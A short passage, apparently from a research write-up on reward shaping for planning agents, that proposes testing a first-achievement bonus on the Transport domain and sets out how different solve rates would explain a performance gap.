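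Researchers could first run a smaller experiment that adds a first-achievement bonus to the planning study and tests it on Transport, where the existing gap of about 41 points is large enough to study with a few runs. If agents with the bonus solved about 30% of problems, as they did with rewards for rises in M, the likely cause of the gap would be the missing penalty for losses. If they solved about 70%, the more likely cause would be that M gives no reward for delivering a new package after losing an earlier one.
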